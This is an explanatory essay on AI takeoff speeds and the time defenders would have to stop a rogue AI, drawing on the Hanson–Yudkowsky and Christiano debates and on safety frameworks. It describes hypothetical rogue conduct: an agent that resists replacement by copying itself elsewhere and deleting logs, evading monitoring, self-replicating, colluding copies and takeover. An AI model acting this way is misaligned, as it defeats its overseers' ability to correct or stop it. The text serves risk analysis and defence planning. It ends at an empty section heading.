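# How the size and speed of AI capability gains affect the time available to stop a rogue AI

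## What rogue AI, takeoff and discontinuity mean

A rogue AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not approve and resists attempts to correct or stop it. For example, a software agent running on a company's servers would be rogue if it learned that engineers planned to replace it, copied itself to a rented machine elsewhere and deleted the logs that would show where it went. A chatbot that states a wrong drug dose is faulty but not rogue, because it does nothing to prevent a correction. A program that writes phishing emails for a criminal is not rogue either, because it is doing what its user wants.

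People are more likely to stop an AI system that turns against its operators if it is still fairly weak, and if an even weaker system has already tried something similar, so that they know what to look for. Both conditions depend on how AI capability grows, and in particular on whether there is a period when AI systems are dangerous but people can still beat them. Researchers have argued about this for decades, mostly using the term "takeoff", and much of the argument has come from people using that word to mean different things.

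Capability means what a system can get done when it tries. For a rogue AI, the abilities that matter include breaking into computers, deceiving people and carrying out a plan over several weeks. These abilities may improve at different rates. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of competing definitions, includes the view of the researcher Tobias Baumann, who expects AI to surpass humans in some fields while still trailing in others, so that there is no particular moment when it becomes "human-level". Most writers on takeoff still use a single scale of capability, which is a useful simplification as long as it isn't treated as an actual measurement.

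### Jumps and discontinuities

A capability jump is the difference in capability between one AI system and the next one built. If the best existing system can finish programming jobs that take a person an hour, and its successor can finish jobs that take a person a week, then nobody has the chance to study a system that can only handle jobs that take a day.

A discontinuity is a jump much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Barnett takes the idea from Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied sudden advances in past technologies. Grace measures a discontinuity by the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the old pace. If scores on a test have risen by 2 points a year and a new system scores 20 points above the last one, that is a ten-year discontinuity. If scores had been rising by 20 points a year, with one new system each year, the same 20-point jump would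 have been on trend and so not a discontinuity.

Grace's measure requires choosing which period of the past to extrapolate, and that choice can determine the result. Barnett points out that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have badly underestimated the next century's progress.

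### Takeoff, self-improvement and explosion

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long it lasts. If the first system that can do a competent engineer's job appears three years before one that outclasses every engineer alive, takeoff lasts about three years. People in the field use "timelines" for the separate question of when takeoff begins. For example, a forecast made in 2000 that human-level AI was almost thirty years away, and that vastly superhuman AI would follow within a year, would combine long timelines with a fast takeoff.

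Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. For example, an AI system might find a cheaper way to train its successor, and the more capable successor then finds the next saving sooner. Eric Drexler, another writer in Barnett's catalogue, treats this as a matter of degree, ranging from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself with hardly any outside help.

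Feedback of this kind can be too weak to notice. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives Google as an example. Suppose Google makes it 10% quicker to find things with its search engine. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so they save 0.05% of their time and produce the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast.

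An intelligence explosion is self-accelerating AI progress that compresses years of gains into months or less. A strong loop might produce one. For example, AI systems doing research might make as much progress between January and June as human researchers had made in the previous decade, and then make as much again by August.

### Three properties inside "fast takeoff"

"Fast takeoff" can mean that one system is far more capable than the one before it, that capability rises a great deal each month, or that the rise keeps speeding up. These don't always occur together. Suppose a developer's best system scores 10 on a test where every point is worth the same.

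Say the developer finishes a new system every week, each one point better than the last. After a year the score is 62. The score has risen quickly but at a constant pace, and no step was bigger than one point.

If the developer instead produces nothing new for two years and then finishes a system that scores 60, the average gain is 25 points a year, less than half the rate of the weekly releases. But no one has had a system scoring 20 or 40 to examine.

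Alternatively, every step could be one point, with the first taking a year and each later step taking half as long as the one before. At eighteen months the score is 12 and progress looks slow. The tenth point arrives about 17 hours before the end of the second year, and in theory an unlimited number of further points follow in those 17 hours. No real process could do that, because something would run out first. Still, the example shows how acceleration alone can produce extreme speed with no step larger than one point.

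World economic output has accelerated in roughly this way. Its growth over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the takeoff debate, notes that this record could be called continuous, because it follows a single trend, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay settles on "continuous, but fast".

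Smooth progress can also be hard to predict. A commenter on *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, another essay about the terminology, observes that this could happen if AI advances through many small innovations but the rate at which they arrive varies a lot.

### From Good to Christiano

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in *Advances in Computers* (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would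 "unquestionably" follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that a rogue AI does not meet.

Good did not say how long the explosion would take, and later writers argued largely about that. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, as Dai and Crowley record in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to outstrip everything else in the world over weeks or hours, a fast, local rise that he called "FOOM". He named recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, though Barnett says he later suggested that it was not required.

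Hanson's opening post in his exchange with Yudkowsky, which they later published as a book, was about companies that make tools. Tools can help improve one another, and occasionally conditions allow a whole set of them to improve together unusually quickly. He expected AI to arrive in something like this way, through many contributors, as farming and industry had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, accordingly presents him as the gradualist of the two. Hanson also thought growth could be fast, and argued that software emulations of human brains could make the economy double within months. But he rejected the prospect of one project racing ahead of everybody else.

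Bostrom, a philosopher, dropped most of that vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014) and classified takeoffs only by how long they last. He measured from the point when a machine is roughly human-level to the point when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. These bands leave out takeoffs that last weeks. Bostrom chose them based on what people could do in each. Over decades, governments could react and engineers could test each stronger system in turn, but over a few hours people could do little that they had not prepared beforehand.

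Bostrom also proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power", the effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. He called the point after which most of the effort comes from the AI system itself "crossover". He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The research group AI Impacts considers his three bands consistent with common usage, but adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened remain vague.

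In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion that anyone could in principle check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Barnett calls a third possibility, that output never doubles within a year, "no takeoff". Christiano gave his reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff alongside the definition. He became the best-known defender of that view and later debated Yudkowsky, though the Astral Codex Ten essay reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

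Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can give different results for the same events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that capability may climb quickly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the results. Bostrom's measure would count that period as part of the takeoff, even though there would be nothing unusual in the output figures.

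### Why a "slow" takeoff can be very quick

World output now grows a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, more than six times the present rate. So even the early phase of Christiano's slow takeoff would be unlike anything in recorded economic history.

A simple model shows how quickly a takeoff could happen. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AI can do any work people do, so world output is the sum of human and AI output. It also assumes that AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, the model gives the following yearly figures.

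| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Between year 0 and year 4 world output grows by a factor of 1.98, and any ordinary growth in human output would carry it past 2. World output then doubles in a single year for the first time, between years 4 and 5. By Christiano's definition this is a slow takeoff, but only just, since it would be a fast one if AI output grew much faster than threefold a year. In year 2 AI produces about a ninth as much as people do, and by year 5 it produces three times as much. AI output triples every year throughout, and world growth accelerates because AI makes up a larger share of the total each year. Bostrom would have called the same takeoff "moderate".

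For this reason, some people want to stop using the word "slow". *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and suggests that a smooth takeoff might well come sooner, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout. Tom Davidson also thinks "slow" is a misnomer. In his 2023 model of takeoff, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. The review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually from one millimetre to the next but is too steep to ski down safely.

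New adjectives may not help much. One commenter in the terminology dispute said that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter usually names a starting point and an end point instead, then says how long the period between them might last. One example is the period from when senior government officials first take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously to when some group of AI systems, acting together, could take over the world if they chose to.

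## How jump size determines whether there is a response window

The danger threshold, D, is the level of capability at which a rogue AI could do serious harm. The defeat threshold, U, is the higher level at which defenders could no longer stop it. A rogue AI slightly above D might shut down a hospital's computers or empty a bank's accounts, but engineers could still track down its copies and switch off the machines they run on. Above U, it could copy itself faster than anyone could find the copies, or disable the people and systems looking for them.

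The response window is the period during which the most capable existing AI, if it went rogue, would fall between D and U. The window can therefore open and close without any AI going rogue.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a concept similar to U in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. An AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. People are safe from a takeover until an AI gains this advantage, because no AI could carry one out, and after that they are safe only if the AI chooses not to.

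Some writers use a single threshold. Material accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides time into "Before", when AI is not yet powerful enough to kill everyone, and "After". Developers have to align AI Before, meaning give it the goals they intend, and the alignment has to last into After. A single threshold leaves out how long AI might be dangerous but still beatable. A commenter on the essay *The problem*, who thinks it relies on a very fast takeoff, argues that judging whether a takeover was likely would be far more complicated if people had three years to work with near-human AI.

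### When progress is smooth

A simple model shows how the window depends on the pace of progress. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured D or U and the numbers are invented. Put D at 60 on a scale of capability and U at 75, so that the gap between them, G = U − D, is 15 points. If the best system improves smoothly by g points a year, then:

response window = G / g

At 15 points a year the window lasts 12 months. At 30 points a year it lasts 6.

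Defenders can't use all of that time. Somebody has to notice that AI systems have become dangerous, and then people have to agree on a response and carry it out. What remains is the usable warning time:

usable warning time = G / g − time to detect − time to respond

If detection and response together take 3 months, defenders have 9 usable months at the slower speed and 3 at the faster one. Doubling the speed halves the window from 12 months to 6, but it cuts the usable time by two thirds because the delays stay the same length. If the delays took 6 months, doubling the speed would leave no usable time.

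The length of the delays depends on the response. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimates that human decision-makers need days or weeks to understand a threat and coordinate. With a delay of three weeks, doubling the speed would remove only slightly more than half of the usable time. Three weeks might be enough to shut down one company's servers, but governments usually need much longer to negotiate an agreement.

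People outside the company that builds a system may also start responding late. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the date a model becomes available inside a company is not always public. If a developer uses a dangerous system internally for 4 months before releasing it, outsiders lose 4 of their 12 months before they have anything to notice.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a similar model. Its capability index runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory working at full speed, with half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. If D were at 0.25 and U at 0.75, steady growth would give a window of 9 months. But growth in the model speeds up as AI helps with the research, so a gap of the same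 size takes less time to cross higher on the index.

That paper also describes a drawback of long windows. A laboratory that slows down has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level, so the hazards add up. Likewise, in the simple model, a 12-month window gives people a year to respond, but any rogue AI could do serious harm during that year.

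### When systems arrive in steps

Suppose each new system is J points better than the last, with nothing built in between. To keep the average speed at g points per year, a new system must arrive every J/g years. With J = 30 and g = 15, a system 30 points better arrives every two years.

A system that arrives at 65 is dangerous but beatable. If its successor arrives at 95 two years later, the response window lasts two years. If the systems instead arrive at 25, 55 and 85, there is no window, because the system at 55 is too weak to do serious harm and the system at 85 is too strong to stop.

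Nobody plans these steps around thresholds that nobody can see, so it is reasonable to treat their position as random. Imagine a ruler with a mark every 30 points, and a strip of paper 15 points wide that someone drops onto it. The strip covers a mark half the time. In general, the chance that at least one system lands in the gap is G/J, or certainty if the steps are no bigger than the gap:

chance of a window = min(1, G / J)

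The following figures all assume a gap of 15 points and an average speed of 15 points a year.

| Step size (J) | Time between systems | Chance of a window | Length if there is one | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 months | 100% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 8 months | 100% | 8 or 16 months | 12 months |
| 15 | 12 months | 100% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 20 | 16 months | 75% | 16 months | 12 months |
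| 30 | 24 months | 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 60 | 48 months | 25% | 48 months | 12 months |

At a given speed, step size doesn't change the average length of the window, but once the steps are bigger than the gap, there may be no window. Faster progress shortens the window. If progress in 30-point steps doubles to 30 points a year, a new system arrives every year instead of every two. The chance of a window is still one half, but a window that opens lasts 12 months instead of 24.

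The average usable time can make large steps look better than they are. With 3 months of delays, smooth progress leaves 9 usable months every time. Steps of 30 points leave 21 months half the time and none the other half, which averages 10.5. If failing to stop a rogue AI is irreversible, 9 certain months are much better than an even chance of 21 or none.

Large steps can help very slow defenders, although they harm those who would have been quick enough under smooth progress. Defenders who need 15 months always run out of time under smooth progress, because the window is only 12 months long. With 30-point steps, they have enough time in half of all cases.

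Even when there is no response window, people could use the time before the jump to prepare. In the sequence 25, 55, 85, they have two years with a system only 5 points short of dangerous. But no system has been capable of serious harm at that point, so people who want to prepare may struggle to convince others.

### Jumps without a pause

Every big step so far has followed a long pause, and these pauses keep the average window at 12 months. But a breakthrough might come without a pause. Suppose the best system improves steadily at 15 points a year, but after every 30 points of steady progress a discovery adds another 30 points overnight. The system then gains 60 points every two years, or 30 points a year on average, and the average window falls to 6 months.

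If the gap falls at random, there is a one-in-four chance that ordinary progress crosses all of it, which gives defenders the full 12 months, and a one-in-four chance that an overnight jump crosses all of it, which gives them no time. In the other half of cases, a jump removes part of the window. This type of jump is worse for defenders than one that follows a pause, because it makes the window uncertain and also shortens it on average. It is also the type that counts as a discontinuity under Grace's measure, since it puts capability years ahead of the old trend.

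A measure of speed can miss a large jump if a pause comes before it. Anterola and colleagues propose a common alarm for AI companies that would go off if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They calculate the rate as the gain in a company's benchmark score from one leading model to the next, divided by the time between the two models. A 30-point jump after 24 months and a 1.25-point jump every month both give a rate of 15 points a year, so neither would set off the alarm.

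An overnight discovery would set off the alarm, but only after the new system already exists. If the discovery adds 30 points during a three-month interval, on top of 3.75 points of ordinary progress, the rate comes to 135 points a year, nine times the trend. Anterola and colleagues designed the alarm to detect AI speeding up AI research, and a rate is a sensible measure for that purpose. But it can't be used to predict whether the next system will land in the gap.

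### How wide a safety margin has to be

Developers can also set an alarm at a capability level below D. In the step model, the alarm must be at least J points below D to guarantee that some system sets it off before a dangerous one exists. With 30-point steps, an alarm 10 points below D gives advance notice only a third of the time.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. According to the paper, developers can tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. The paper predicts that developers will handle a few surprises with emergency efforts, but says that doing so regularly would be too expensive.

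*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for never describing its "safety buffer" or what determines how often it runs the early-warning tests it promises. The developer says that if progress threatens the buffer, it may test more often or change the level that triggers the alarm. More frequent testing helps when capability rises quickly in small steps. It does little about a large jump, because there is no intermediate system to test unless the developer examines partly trained versions. To prepare for a large jump, the developer has to lower the alarm level.

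Google DeepMind assumes no large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort used to develop AI, but it makes no such assumption about calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years of work in three months, progress might look smooth when plotted against effort and still cross the whole gap before a government could meet. Google DeepMind's answer is that AI would have to help with safety planning and monitoring too. In the model, that help would shorten the delays, which so far have stayed fixed however fast AI improves.

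### Uneven capability

The model's biggest simplification is that it measures capability on a single scale. Serious harm may require only one strong skill, while surviving everything defenders try afterwards probably requires many. A rogue AI that is excellent at hacking but poor at logistics could black out a city, then lose because it couldn't keep its own machines supplied with power and spare parts. Google DeepMind gives the same reasoning for worrying less about narrow jumps. If an AI suddenly improves greatly at one skill, its other abilities probably become the bottleneck.

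This kind of unevenness widens the gap. If it raises U from 75 to 90, G grows from 15 points to 30. With 30-point steps, the chance of a window then rises from 50% to 100%.

One weak skill can greatly reduce the chance that a long plan succeeds. Suppose a rogue AI has to break into a network, copy itself out, pay for new machines and keep those machines running. It has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first three tasks, provided the earlier ones have worked, and a 10% chance of keeping the machines running. The whole plan then succeeds about 7% of the time. Making the AI perfect at the first three tasks raises that to only 10%. But if its chance of keeping the machines running rises to 50% while the other chances stay at 90%, the plan succeeds about 36% of the time.

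When an AI's capabilities are uneven, the response window can stay open for a long time and then close abruptly once a modest improvement removes the last bottleneck. Someone watching the AI's hacking scores would see nothing unusual when this happens.

Anterola and colleagues multiply probabilities in this way to model human attackers who use AI. Their evidence on biological weapons shows how uneven the abilities can be. By spring 2026, leading models scored about 52% on a test of hands-on virology knowledge, while experts scored about 22%. Yet the models had added little to people's ability to carry out a whole attack. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' protocol scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, but Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so the differences may be noise.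 Anterola and colleagues say the remaining barriers are physical work and practical know-how.

They also warn against trusting a bottleneck too much. If there are two independent ways past an obstacle, one that works 10% of the time and another that works 50%, an attacker who can try both gets through 55% of the time. A rogue AI that is bad at logistics might likewise hire or deceive people who are good at it.

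Nobody knows which combination of skills would put an AI above U. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists abilities that might matter, including deception, persuasion, planning, evading oversight and self-replication, but says that experts disagree about which combination or level is necessary. It cites 2025 tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other parts of copying themselves. Newer models may have a different weakest skill.

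A system's capability is also not enough to predict how likely it is to turn rogue. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 leading models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models pursued harmful aims while evading monitoring in long simulations, and capability alone could not explain the differences between models. Two systems at the same point between D and U could therefore present very different risks.

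### Copies and computing power

The number of copies of an AI running can matter as much as how skilled each one is. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than humans could still defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival human civilisation in population and resources. He compares these AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

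In the model, having many cooperating copies lowers U. If a single rogue AI becomes unbeatable at 75 but a million cooperating copies become unbeatable at 65, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5. With smooth progress at 15 points a year, this shortens the window from 12 months to 4. With 30-point steps, the chance of having a window falls from one in two to one in six.

*Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that once there is an AI that could take over with a million instances, a million instances would soon be running. It estimates that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release.

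But copies that a company is running do not automatically work for a rogue AI. If training has given a model bad goals, every copy may share them, and the company's own data centres would be running the rogue copies. But a single copy that escapes has only the machines it can rent or steal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore also considers what each system is connected to, what it has permission to do and how critical those connections are. The same model could be harmless on an isolated test machine but impossible to stop once it has access to a large cloud provider.

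Carlsmith distinguishes several ways AI systems could win. One agent might be able to take over alone, several might succeed by cooperating, or several might overwhelm people without cooperating because they all seek power within a fairly short period. A group could become able to win before any of its members could alone, so U for the group may be lower. The time between attempts also matters. If one AI escapes in January and another in July, people may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins, but if the escapes come days apart, people have to fight both at once.

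He also thinks that, at some point, the only way to stop a powerful AI agent may be to rely on others like it. These defenders raise the level of capability a single agent would need to take over alone, but if they can coordinate with the agent they are guarding against, the group may already be strong enough to take over together.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* warns that people won't necessarily know when an AI first becomes able to take over. This matters even if progress is perfectly smooth. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 5 points or 25. The average is still 15, but at 15 points a year the window lasts either 4 months or 20, so defenders who need 6 months have a 50% chance of not having enough time.

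D is hard to locate too. The closest things to an official danger threshold are the levels at which AI companies promise to add safeguards against people misusing their models, and these levels differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues compared the levels for hacking. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result. A model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had put off setting a level for hacking, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy.

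Both thresholds can also move. A city that connects its water system to the internet may lower D even if no AI improves. U depends on how powerful the rest of the world is compared with the AI, so defenders can raise it. The formula G/g treats the gap as fixed, which is only reasonable over short periods.

### What else a jump changes

In *takes on takeoff*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao lists reasons to care about discontinuities, several of which concern time and fit the model well. A discontinuity would make it harder to coordinate a slowdown and to know when the critical moment was near. It could also leave "less/negative time" between a warning shot (a harmful incident that people survive) and the end. The formula gives negative time when the delays are longer than the window. If the window lasts 2 months and the delays take 3, defenders are ready a month after the AI has become unbeatable.

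But Gao's main concern, which the model leaves out, is that methods that keep AI systems aligned before a discontinuity may stop working, or work much less well, after it. Research done before the jump may not carry over either, and past success may give people a false sense of security. Methods that use one AI system to supervise a slightly more capable one also depend on there being no big jump between the two.

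This makes large steps more harmful than the table suggests. Suppose a system at 65 replaces one at 35, which opens a 24-month window. Defenders developed their tests and monitoring on the old system, and the closest thing they have to a trusted AI supervisor is 30 points behind the new one. If they need 9 months to build methods that work on the new system and another 3 to detect a problem and respond, they have 12 usable months left. With smooth progress, they could have adjusted their methods gradually. Gao thinks the damage depends on the kind of jump. If the new system is internally similar to the old one, some of the old methods may still work.

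Defenders could still fall behind if progress is fast but smooth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as the capability of AI minus the capacity of people, institutions and technical safeguards to control it. Unlike the gap between D and U, this gap is worse when it is larger. It grows whenever AI capability rises faster than control capacity, and the paper states that this doesn't require an abrupt jump. If AI capability rises by 15 points a year and control capacity by 5, the gap widens by 10 points a year, even if both rise smoothly.

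Sienicki and Sienicki give no real figures, because nobody has a common scale for AI capability and control capacity. They caution that a widening gap may stay within a safe margin for some time, while a constant gap may already be unsafe. It also isn't necessarily dangerous if AI systems change faster than people can assess them and respond, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, or a developer may postpone deployment until the response is ready.

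Their definition also works for capability that rises in steps. Suppose control capacity rises by 5 points a year while the best AI system stays the same for two years. The gap narrows by 10 points, and safeguards appear to be catching up. Then a system 30 points better arrives, and the gap is 20 points wider than it was at the start. Smooth progress would have widened the gap by the same amount over the two years, but people would have seen it widening all along.

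## Arguments that capability will jump, and the replies

Technologies usually improve in small steps, so anyone who expects a large capability jump needs a reason to think AI will be different. The best-known argument is based on human evolution.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The argument has four steps.

1. Human and chimpanzee brains contain the same main structures. The human brain is three or four times larger, but it has no extra part that does engineering.
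2. The brains of our ancestors reached that size gradually.
3. Humans can nevertheless do things that chimpanzees can't do even badly, such as travel to the moon. A modest change in a brain can therefore cause a huge change in what an animal can do.
4. A modest improvement to an AI system might have a similarly huge effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They call it a threshold effect, like a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in an online chat debating takeoff with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He contrasted a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999, where each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, with a factor of 1.001. Starting from a million neutrons, the first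 reaction has about 45 left after 10,000 rounds, and the second has about 22 billion.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds a comparison with primate brains. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, without any dramatic result, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. If AI works the same way, developers could enlarge their models many times with ordinary results before one enlargement caused a dramatic jump in capability.

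The same essay quotes Christiano's reply that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science, so evolution could leave simple improvements in that ability unused for millions of years. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defends this reply in the comments on Richard Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He imagines studying physics for years and then taking up abstract algebra. His skill at algebra would leap suddenly because of the mathematics he had learned for physics, but his skill at physics would show no such leap. AI developers are always trying to make useful systems, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

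Yudkowsky thinks it hardly matters what evolution was selecting for. He argues in Yudkowsky and Christiano that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and that a few genes turned an animal suited to chimpanzee life into one that could eventually build a nuclear plant. He concludes that there must be designs in which a small change produces a large gain in ability, and that AI developers might come across one. He accepts that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability.

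Ngo, also an AI researcher, is sceptical of Christiano's reply for other reasons. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he splits it into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for culture, meaning the ability to learn from others and build on what they know. Ngo gave this a 50% chance of being true. The second, which he gave a 30% chance, is that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. A commenter pointed out that if the reply needs both claims, it has about an 85% chance of failing. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, partly because he wasn't sure these were the right claims to argue about.

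He doubts the first claim because of how skills spread. If each animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first bad copy comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95%, it comes at the twentieth. A small improvement in memory could therefore double how long a skill survives, and culture might take off suddenly even in a species that evolution was selecting for culture. Another commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Animals might teach each other to fish long before they could teach each other to build houses, so the number of skills they share could still rise gradually.

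On the second claim, Ngo points out that researchers overlook things too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique *Perceptrons*. Developers may also be unable to train directly for the abilities they want. If they train on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over, they are in much the same position as evolution. Shah replies that what developers optimize for matters more than how skilled they are at it. Even a clumsy developer that keeps checking whether its systems are useful should get fairly smooth gains in usefulness.

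The evolutionary argument is weaker for AI that learns from human writing. Early humans had to develop language and science, but today's models get some knowledge of both in training. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the book's supplement that language and science may therefore not act as thresholds for AI, though they think something else might.

Christiano's reply also doesn't rule out sudden jumps in the abilities a rogue AI would use to avoid being stopped, because he says that qualities nobody is optimising can change very quickly. Developers want their systems to be useful, but they aren't trying to make them good at hiding from their operators or surviving a shutdown. Those abilities could rise suddenly while usefulness rises smoothly, although skills such as planning and programming contribute to both.

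### One missing insight

Some machines do almost nothing until every essential part works. Yudkowsky remarks that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower (Yudkowsky and Christiano). The missing-insight argument assumes that general intelligence also depends on several parts working together, and that AI systems already have most of them. Whoever adds the last part would then have a system far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing parts, but say nobody knows what the last one is or how close developers are to finding it.

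Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replies that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an extremely intelligent one would still transform the world, so developers would have strong reason to build and sell it.

This reply depends partly on the size of the industry. Christiano argued in Yudkowsky and Christiano that when many people have already searched an area, they seldom find a small idea that has a big impact without much further work. He accepted that sharp gains can happen in neglected fields. He thought DeepMind's Go-playing programs made such a gain because Go research had moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even this jump equaled only a few years of progress. He expected AI companies to have invested trillions of dollars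 before AI became powerful enough to take over. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent only $100 billion on research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports the reply with an example about guns. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled slightly faster than 500 metres per second, and existing guns fired them at only 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to pass that threshold. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since they released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives but were not clearly cheaper for the same effect.

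That is a good reason to expect smooth economic returns. It is less reassuring about rogue AI, because defenders have to deal with what the system can do, no matter how much its developer spent on it.

Yudkowsky gave Christiano several answers in their 2021 exchange. One was that having 95% of the ideas needn't produce even 10% of the effect. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Another was that a worse version may exist only briefly before the better one. The first nuclear pile to become critical was almost critical only an hour earlier.

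He also doubted that intermediate systems would get much use. Designing a vaccine already took about a day, he said, and getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. Regulation could similarly keep imperfect AI out of most of the economy until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

The hour-long example shows a limit in Christiano's argument. If a worse version always comes first, progress comes in small steps, but those steps could still follow one another very quickly. Christiano therefore needs a separate claim about speed, which he made in the chat. He expected that once AI's output in a field matched people's, it would take about a year, rather than a few weeks, to become twice as impactful.

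Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed even about whether a system already in use, OpenAI's then-new programming model Codex, was a jump. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, because the next-best programming assistant in use had been useless. Christiano said that Codex was still not useful and that such models improved steadily as developers made them larger. He expected programming assistants to start out bad and improve in small steps. A first product can look like a jump to people who never saw the prototypes, even if progress inside the laboratory was smooth.

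### Unused computing power

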